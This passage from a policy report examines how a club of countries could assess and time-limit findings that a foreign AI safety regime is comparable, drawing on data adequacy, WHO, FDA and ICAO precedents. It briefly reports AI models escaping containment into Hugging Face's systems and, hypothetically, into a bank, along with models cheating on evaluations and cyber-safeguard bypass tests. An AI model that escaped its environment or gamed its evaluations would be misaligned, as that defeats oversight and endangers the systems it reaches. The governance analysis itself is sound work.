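| FATF round | Evaluations of all the countries in turn | Nearly 6 years |
| British institute's cyber test of one model | Start of testing on 10 November 2026 to publication on 1 December | 3 weeks |

Brazil looks fast partly because its period starts later. Digital Policy Alert dates it from the formal launch, when the European Commission had already studied Brazilian law and drafted its finding. Measured from the same point, Japan took less than five months and South Korea six. Most of the time went on earlier talks, during which South Korea changed its law to make its data protection authority independent. Brazil was also a fairly easy case. The European Data Protection Board found Brazil's rules closely aligned with the EU's (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise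 Data Protection Standards*).

The nine years for marine mammals include a five-year grace period for exporting countries, which the US government extended three times. NOAA Fisheries (formally the National Marine Fisheries Service, or NMFS) had until 30 November 2025 to finish its findings, but it agreed to issue them by 1 September to settle a lawsuit (NMFS 2025). When it later had to reconsider four countries' crab fisheries, it needed only about six months.

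An AI club could therefore probably read a well-prepared country's law and decide within half a year. Checking how the law is applied in practice takes longer. The FATF's 18 months are a better guide for that step, because its evaluators visit the country and question officials.

Tests of models are much quicker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes about 1,000 runs to measure how long a task a model can handle. In theory these take a day, but in practice, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

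### How fast the models change

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure.

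GPT-6.2 Astra soon broke into the network on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results.

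METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs, and most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR (2026), its original data showed the best models' time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Suppose a review takes T months and the measure doubles every d months. By the time the finding appears, the measure has grown by a factor of:

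2^(T/d)

If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every six months, it will grow eightfold during an 18-month review. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would grow about sixfold, and if the doubling time fell to four months, almost 23-fold.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the human experts needed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is six months, a 10% error would turn eightfold growth over 18 months into anywhere from 6.6-fold to tenfold. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

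But eightfold growth on this measure doesn't mean eight times the danger. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure is also running out of hard enough tasks. By May 2026 METR had warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

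Zero Energy also shows that dangerous abilities can arrive less smoothly than the formula suggests. A regulator that tracked only whether models got in would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail every time and its successor succeed every time.

### What goes out of date

A finding about a regime can stay valid as models improve. Suppose a club has accepted Country B, the hypothetical applicant whose regulator has never blocked a release. It did so after establishing that the regulator is independent, can inspect developers and would be willing to stop a national champion. All of that could still be true when models can do tasks eight times as long, because parliaments rarely rewrite AI laws every six months and regulators don't replace their whole staff in that time.

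The regulator's tests become outdated much faster. If Country B's evaluators had relied on a network like Zero Energy, they would have learned a lot about GPT-5.6 Sol. A few months later, they would have learned only that the newest models were too good for the test. They would then have needed a harder test, and the British institute took five months to build its last one, with help from a security company.

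The standard for adequate protection can also change. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A club that had set its minimum at 60% would soon be accepting regimes that allowed much weaker safeguards than developers could build. Even 91.5% may be too low for Astra, because requests that get through can do more harm when the model is more capable.

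An adjudicator should therefore ask how quickly a country can update its own rules. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that Congress should let an agency change which models a federal AI law covers and which incidents developers must report, because amending a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the need. A finding of comparability should stay accurate for longer if Country B's regulator can raise its requirements by itself. If every change has to go through parliament, the club should plan an early review.

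### Expiry dates

How long a finding stays valid can matter more than how long the review takes. If a club spends 18 months on a review and the finding then lasts four years, evidence from the start of the review will be 66 months old when the finding expires. If the measure doubles every six months, it will have grown 2,048-fold by then. Halving the review to nine months would reduce that to about 724-fold, while keeping the 18-month review and letting the finding last only one year would reduce it to 32-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for five years, but on any steady growth trend, the shorter validity period would help more than the faster review.

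Data keeps flowing if a scheduled review is late, but access ends on an expiry date unless somebody decides to renew it. The Commission's four-yearly reviews will cover Brazil too, according to Duball in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*. The EU gave its 2021 data findings for Britain a four-year expiry date. Britain was still changing its data law as that date approached, so the EU extended the findings by six months and renewed them that December. The deadline made officials look again, but they could still give themselves more time.

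The sooner findings expire, the more reviews an adjudicator has to run. A club that judges twenty outside regimes and needs 18 months for each review would have to finish five reviews a year if its findings lasted four years, with seven or eight under way at any moment. If findings lasted one year, it would need thirty under way at once, more than one per regime, because a review started when a finding was issued would not be finished before that finding expired.

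So a one-year finding works only if renewal is much lighter. The club could examine the law and the regulator's independence every four years, and each year check only what goes out of date quickly, such as the regulator's tests, its technical staff and its handling of recent problems. If the yearly check took three months, about five checks would be under way at a time.

An importing state or a club body could run such a calendar. Peer reviewers could do the yearly check as a written follow-up but couldn't repeat the full visit each time, because the FATF needs nearly six years to visit everyone it reviews. The institute network could check each year whether a country's evaluators were using tests that still worked.

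### Capability thresholds and incidents

A fixed review schedule will sometimes be too slow, because a dangerous ability can appear a month after a renewal. A club could also start a review whenever a Country B developer's model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability is one possible threshold for starting a review. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that the model's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out this level. A club should use the same "cannot rule out" wording for its own threshold, because if it waited for proof, the review might start after the model was on the market.

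The club should count only the first time a country's developers cross each threshold. If every new model above a threshold started a review, a company releasing models at Google's pace would cause one about every twelve days. The review could also cover only whether Country B's regulator has the tests, staff and legal powers to deal with that danger.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a developer has crossed a threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open examination of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An adjudicator would need to see such evidence unredacted or trust an evaluator who had seen it.

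The institute network is best placed to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, if it can test the model. But it has no power to reopen a finding, so an importing state or a club body would have to start the review. Peer reviewers could help by sending two or three examiners for a few days to look at only the danger in question.

Serious incidents could start a review in the same way. After an escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, the adjudicator would want to know when the home regulator found out, what it asked the developer to do and whether it checked that the developer had done it. Getting those answers could take weeks instead of months.

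This gives governments a reason to hide incidents. If reporting an incident puts market access at risk, Country B's regulator may decide that it wasn't serious enough to report. The club could respond to a prompt report with a short inquiry during which access continued, but question the whole finding if it learned about an incident from a journalist. Some regulators would still hide incidents in the hope that nobody would find out.

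### Provisional acceptance

If a country with a good regime has to wait outside the club until the review is finished, its companies lose 18 months of sales. The club could admit the country provisionally after reading its law, as members of the ozone treaty did when they gave some countries temporary exemptions based on those countries' own data.

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the club should admit a regime only when the chance that it is too weak is below 10%, and few adjudicators could be that confident after reading a statute. But the club could restrict trial access to models that an institute has tested and found to be below the dangerous thresholds. If that made a false acceptance only three times as bad, the club could admit a regime when the chance was below 25%. The tests would take weeks, so their results could be ready long before the comparability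 finding.

Importing states and club bodies could offer trial access, peer reviewers could recommend it, and institutes could supply the tests. But a trial risks becoming permanent. Once hospitals use Country B's models, ending the trial would disrupt their work, and ministers would hear their complaints before receiving the final report. The club should set the end date at the start and require a vote to extend it.

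### Emergency suspension

Sometimes a club would need to act within days, for example if it learned that Country B's regulator had approved a model that was helping people break into power stations. The importing state is by far the best at responding this quickly because it can act alone, as Britain did when it stopped flights to Sharm el Sheikh.

The European Commission acts for 27 countries but can still suspend a data finding immediately. Under the EU's general rules, such an urgent measure lasts at most six months, and the Commission must put it to a committee of national officials within 14 days. If the committee votes against it, the Commission must repeal it. A club body could copy this by letting its director suspend a finding for 30 days, after which the suspension would end unless the members voted to continue it.

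Peer review is too slow for emergencies, and the institute network could only issue a warning. That warning might still prompt the others to act, since a trade ministry is unlikely to discover a new danger by itself.

A suspension should come with conditions for lifting it. OpenAI restarted a paused training run on 28 August 2026, once it had new safety requirements in place. A club could tell Country B that access would resume once the regulator had retested the model and confirmed the fix. Without conditions, officials may leave a suspension in force because nobody wants to be blamed for ending it.

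Suspension works best on models that run on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off customers in member countries. It does little once people have downloaded a model's weights, so the club has to get its decision on open-weight models right before they are released.

### The objection from investors

Companies may not invest in a market that could close to them next year. Suppose a developer in Country B expects to need five years to earn back the cost of building a product for hospitals in the club. If its country's finding must be renewed every year, and each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the developer has about a 59% chance of keeping access through all five renewals. A four-year finding would need only one renewal in that period, so the chance would be 90%.

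Each renewal is also a chance to ask for something else, as the EU did when it tied its short-term recognition of the Swiss stock exchanges to an unrelated treaty.

A club could reduce the bargaining by fixing in its founding rules how long findings last, so that nobody could give Country B six months and a friendlier country four years. It could also list the safety grounds for refusing renewal and make the adjudicator publish which one applied. Such a rule would have made the Swiss decisions much harder to defend, because the exchanges had met every condition. But a member could still find a safety reason for a refusal it wanted on other grounds.

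The investment problem is harder, because some of the uncertainty is real. If Country B's regulator may fall behind next year's models, a four-year finding moves that risk from the developer to the public in club countries without removing it. The developer can at least do something about the risk, for instance by supporting a bigger budget for its regulator.

Developers and their customers also need certainty for different lengths of time. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so a one-year finding could cover much of its time on sale. A hospital that has built a model into its records system needs several years. When a finding lapses, the club could block only new models, as it would while a withdrawal is under appeal, and keep the power to suspend existing ones in an emergency. Country B's developers would still risk losing the market for their next model, but a hospital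 could sign a five-year contract for the current one.

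## Can the work be divided among several adjudicators?

To judge whether Country B's AI safety regime is comparable, a club needs people who can test models, people who can question a regulator, and governments that can close a market at short notice. A comparison of the four adjudicators working alone shows that none of them does all three well.

| | Importing state | Club body | Peer review | Institute network |
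|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Reads laws well, but few states can test frontier models | Has to hire or borrow testers, then learns from each case | Examiners know enforcement from their own jobs, but few know models | Tests models best, but has little experience of judging regulators |
| Legitimacy | Answers to its own voters, not to the refused country | Treats applicants alike, but outsiders have no vote | Countries under review also review others | Ten members, without China, India or Latin America |
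| Resistance to capture | Wants trade deals and allies as well as safety | Needs its members' money | States go easy on their friends | Needs developers' cooperation and its own governments' support |
| Appeal rights | National courts can often review a finding | Only the appeals that members create | A country can contest the draft and later show improvement | A country can only ask for another test |
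| Speed | Days in an emergency, months or years for a full finding | Quick if staff decide, slower if members vote | Up to about 18 months for one country | Weeks for a model, but no record with regimes |

The weaknesses are in different places, so a club could give each adjudicator the part of the work it does best.

### Four jobs

Gathering facts takes several kinds of specialist. An engineer can tell whether Country B's evaluators overlook dangers, while a former inspector is better at finding out what happened to their reports.

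One committee should then judge comparability for all the members by weighing those facts against the club's standard, because ten committees would reach conflicting findings. The committee needs lawyers and engineers, but they don't have to run the tests themselves.

Deciding on access means choosing how much risk to accept in return for useful products. Importing governments are suited to making that choice because their voters can punish them for choosing badly. Appeals must go to people who did none of the earlier work.

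Separating the jobs also makes it harder to present a political decision as a technical one. World Bank managers could improve China's ranking because they controlled the data behind it. The European Commission's decisions on Swiss stock exchanges were easier to recognize as political because they stated that the exchanges met every condition.

### A list of trustworthy medicines regulators

Many countries lack the resources to evaluate every new medicine themselves, so their regulators rely on work done elsewhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps them choose whom to rely on. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework*, a paper from WHO's own regulation department, explains that WHO introduced a tool for benchmarking regulators in 2016 and later used it to build a public list of regulators.

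A regulator volunteers for assessment by WHO, which examines its systems and performance, takes advice from a technical group, and decides whether to list it. Other regulators then decide how much to rely on it. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, described a draft policy under which WHO would invite a regulator to reapply later if it was unlikely to qualify within six to twelve months. An AI club could use the same rule to end an unpromising review without a formal refusal.

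The medicine regulators of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first three on the WHO's list, according to Citeline's *First Three Medicine Regulators Gain ‘WHO-Listed Authority’ Status*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European network, with its 30 national agencies, were added later, followed by Australia and Indonesia in December 2025. The list replaces an older label, "stringent regulatory authority", which depended largely on ties to a body founded by American, European and Japanese regulators and drug companies. Indonesia could qualify under the new system by passing an assessment.

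WHO's list doesn't oblige any country to accept a medicine. WHO provides the facts and a judgment, and each government decides which medicines to allow in its own market.

### Drug factories in Europe and America

In March 2017 the United States and the EU agreed that each would rely on the other's inspections of drug factories after checking that the other's inspectors were good enough.

The European Commission had to assess only the FDA, which it approved that June, while the FDA had to assess 28 national regulators. EU law sets the main rules for all 28, but the FDA noted that each country has some discretion in applying those rules, so it assessed the regulators one by one. FDA staff also watched European inspectors audit one another, which let the FDA use evidence from peer review and still make the decision itself.

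The FDA recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. This was four days before a deadline that could have ended the agreement, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* says the FDA's assessments took five years, so they must have started well before the two sides signed.

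The EU had some leverage over the pace. Until the FDA had recognised every member state, companies still had to test each batch of American-made medicine on arrival in the EU, so American manufacturers had a reason to want Slovakia approved too. Without that condition, the FDA could have recognised the countries with the most factories and left the others waiting.

Even then, the agreement covered routine inspections but left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The two sides had planned to consider adding these by July 2022, and FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* records a decision to return to the question in July 2025.

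The FDA both assessed the European regulators and decided whether to recognise them, so its side of the agreement can't show whether politicians would have followed its advice.

An AI club might also have to assess countries one by one, even when they share a law. But one assessment could be enough for general-purpose models in the EU, because the AI Office enforces the rules for those models centrally.

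### Carbon credits for airlines

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, runs CORSIA, a scheme under which airlines offset some of their emissions by buying carbon credits. The credits come from programmes that, somewhat like regulators, write rules, accredit auditors and approve projects that other people run. ICAO has to decide which programmes are good enough.

Governments nominate 14 to 16 experts to ICAO's Technical Advisory Body. According to the *Terms of Reference (TOR) for the Technical Advisory Body (TAB)*, the experts should have no financial interest in an organisation that would benefit from their appointment. If the experts can't agree on a recommendation, they send both views to the ICAO Council, which represents 36 states and makes the decision.

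ICAO's *Technical Advisory Body (TAB) Procedures* (2024) sets out the steps. Programmes submit a form with supporting evidence, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment. The experts check each programme against every criterion. They can accept an unusual procedure if it produces an equivalent result, but they give no credit for promises. They then recommend one of four outcomes:

- the programme qualifies immediately
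- it qualifies once it has fixed one or two problems
- it should make larger changes and reapply
- it isn't developed enough to assess

In the first round, 14 programmes applied and the Council approved six. By 9 March 2026, 25 programmes had applied. The experts reported in September and the Council decided in November, but the experts were still assessing seven programmes after that.

ICAO's *2019 TAB Assessment* and the later pages in the series list 13 reports from the Technical Advisory Body (TAB), a group of experts, between January 2020 and September 2026. The ICAO Council accepted the recommendations every time.

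That record is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the low stakes. Most carbon programmes have no military power or arms purchases to use as leverage, so they can't pressure governments the way Saudi Arabia reportedly did over the EU's money-laundering list. The experts may also avoid recommendations that they expect the Council to reject.

The Council can also get the outcome it wants by changing the scheme's rules, without overruling the experts on any programme. During the coronavirus pandemic, it moved the scheme's baseline to 2019 emissions. Petsonk writes in *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request to Rewrite First Three Years*, an Environmental Defense Fund statement, that this in effect suspended airlines' duty to offset unless their emissions rose above that level.

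ICAO has no separate body to hear appeals from programmes. Under the procedures, staff are not to "invite or suggest an opportunity for appeals" when they ask an approved programme to accept its terms. A programme that falls short can ask which guidelines it failed and apply again. The Council asked the experts to set up this feedback only in November 2022, more than two and a half years after the first decisions.

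### Country B's application

Suppose an AI club divides the work among all four adjudicators and adds an appeal panel. Country B applies on day 1. The timetable is invented and probably optimistic.

| Days | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Club staff | Check the application and invite evidence from the public |
| 31–90 | Institutes | Test models and Country B's evaluators |
| 31–120 | Peer reviewers | Send questions, visit for a week and write a report |
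| 121–150 | Club committee | Drafts a finding with reasons |
| 151–170 | Country B | Replies to the draft |
| 171–190 | Club committee | Issues the final finding |
| 191–220 | Each importer | Decides on access |
| 221–310 | Appeal panel | Allows 30 days for appeals and rules within another 60 |

Country B's regulator has cleared 20 models. The institutes pick ten at random, and five institutes test two each. At the British institute's recent pace of three weeks per model, testing takes six weeks, which leaves some time to write up the results. The institutes also give Country B's evaluators a model with four known dangers, and the evaluators find three. The institutes report these results without grading the regulator.

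Meanwhile, the peer reviewers ask the head of the regulator why it has never blocked a release. The head says it never needed to. The reviewers ask for every evaluation report that described a serious danger, and receive two. In the first case, emails show that the regulator demanded changes, and the developer's records confirm that it held the model back for five weeks. In the second, the only engineer at the regulator who could have understood the report was on leave, and the developer fixed the problem before anyone there had read it.

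The committee concludes that the regulator is willing to stop a dangerous model but might not notice one in time. In its draft, the committee finds the regime comparable for all but the most capable models, and says it will extend the finding to those once the regulator has hired three more engineers. Country B replies that it has just hired one, and the committee confirms this and reduces the requirement to two.

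Nine importers open their markets on these terms. The tenth, which is quarrelling with Country B over fishing rights, refuses everything. Country B appeals. The panel finds no safety reason for the refusal and gives the importer 60 days to decide again, which takes the case to day 370.

The procedure could stall at several points. Developers might withhold their models, perhaps because their government asked them to. The committee should then go ahead after day 90 and be free to count the missing tests against Country B. An ally on the review team might insist on gentler wording, in which case the reviewers could submit two versions, as ICAO's experts can. If the peer review took 18 months, as an FATF evaluation can, the importers' decisions would come on about day 670.

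Conditional approval can also last a long time. A World Bank forest programme first applied to ICAO in 2020. It won conditional approval in November 2023 to supply credits for 2024 to 2026, but the Council didn't give it full approval until April 2026, when more than two of those three years had passed. Country B could hire its two engineers in a month and then wait far longer for someone to confirm that it had. The club should promise to check within, say, 45 days of hearing from Country B.

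Importers might also put off their decisions. The club could let access begin on day 221 unless the importer had refused in writing. This is less risky than admitting a country by default before anyone has examined it.

### If there is a serious incident

Now suppose that on day 100 a model from Country B's leading developer gets out of its test environment and into a bank's computers.

The institutes would test whether the developer's other models could do the same. The peer reviewers would go back to find out when the regulator learned of the escape and how it responded. If this took 45 days, the importers would decide on day 265 instead of day 220. Any importer that had already given Country B trial access could suspend it at once, and the appeal panel would hear a challenge to the suspension ahead of its other cases.

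The incident would also show whether the regulator uses its power when it has to. Suppose that before the incident an importer put the chance that the regime was too weak at 20%, and that it thinks such an incident is twice as likely under a weak regime as under a good one. The incident raises that chance to 33%. Suppose also that a good regulator would block the model promptly 90% of the time, and a weak one 30%. The chance then falls to 14% if Country B's regulator blocks the model promptly and rises to 78% if it doesn't.

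An importer that considers a false acceptance three times as bad as a false refusal has a limit of 25%. It would have admitted Country B before the incident and would still admit it after a prompt response. A more cautious importer, with a limit of 10%, would refuse in both cases.

The club should also treat dishonesty more severely than incompetence. ICAO gives a carbon programme time to correct a minor failing. If a programme deliberately gave false information or withheld something it should have disclosed, ICAO's procedures call for immediate revocation, though the programme can fix the problem and reapply. Country B should likewise get a chance to repair a weak safeguard, but if it hid the escape, it should lose its access immediately.

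### Who takes the blame, and who pays

If a model from Country B later causes a disaster, the institutes can say they only tested models, and the reviewers can say they only asked questions. A minister can point out that the committee found the regime comparable.

WHO's approach is a partial answer. Regulators that rely on another regulator's work remain "fully responsible for their own decisions", according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices*. Each importer in an AI club could similarly be required to publish its access decision and reasons under a named minister. The institutes, reviewers and committee would sign their own reports, so an inquiry could establish what each had missed. A minister could still blame the committee, but the published reasons would show whether anyone in the ministry had read its finding.

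Testing accounts for most of the work. If four testers spend 15 working days on each of ten models, testing one regime takes 600 person-days. The peer review adds 240 and the committee and its staff add 160, for a total of 1,000 person-days per regime. Twenty regimes would take 20,000 person-days, or about 90 people working full-time for a year. If ten importers each judged all twenty regimes with half as much work per regime, they would need 100,000 person-days in total.

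Those figures are guesses, and a single club body with its own testers might do the job for less because it wouldn't pass files between organisations. But few countries have a frontier developer, so most applicants wouldn't need ten models tested. Small members would gain the most, since they could decide on access using evidence they couldn't afford to collect themselves.

### When governments ignore the experts

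Governments can go years without interfering in technical findings, as ICAO's 13 accepted reports show, but they may quickly start when a rich country objects, as with the EU's 2019 money-laundering list. An AI club would be closer to the EU case, because its findings would affect governments and some of their most valuable companies.

An AI club could make it more awkward for governments to override the committee by publishing its finding before the importers act. ICAO publishes its experts' recommendations only after the Council has decided. Members could also agree in the founding rules that no vote of governments can change the finding. A government that wanted to refuse Country B over fishing rights would then have to do so openly. Governments would still choose the committee's members and write the standard, so some of the pressure would shift to those decisions.

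Importers may also add their own demands to a common finding, much as the United States does in aviation. Lydka Morris's *CORSIA update* (2026) reports that the EU was considering specific requirements for its own airlines in the carbon scheme. The following month, ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter May 2026* (2026) "strongly encouraged" everyone involved to align their policies with its Assembly's decisions. A club without penalties may be able to do no more than encourage alignment.

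An AI club could let importers be stricter than the common finding but not more lenient, because a lenient importer could expose the other nine to risk through resale, while a strict one mainly harms Country B's developers and its own customers. But if all ten importers added their own conditions, Country B would again face ten sets of demands, so the club could require a safety reason for each extra condition and let Country B challenge those conditions before the appeal panel.
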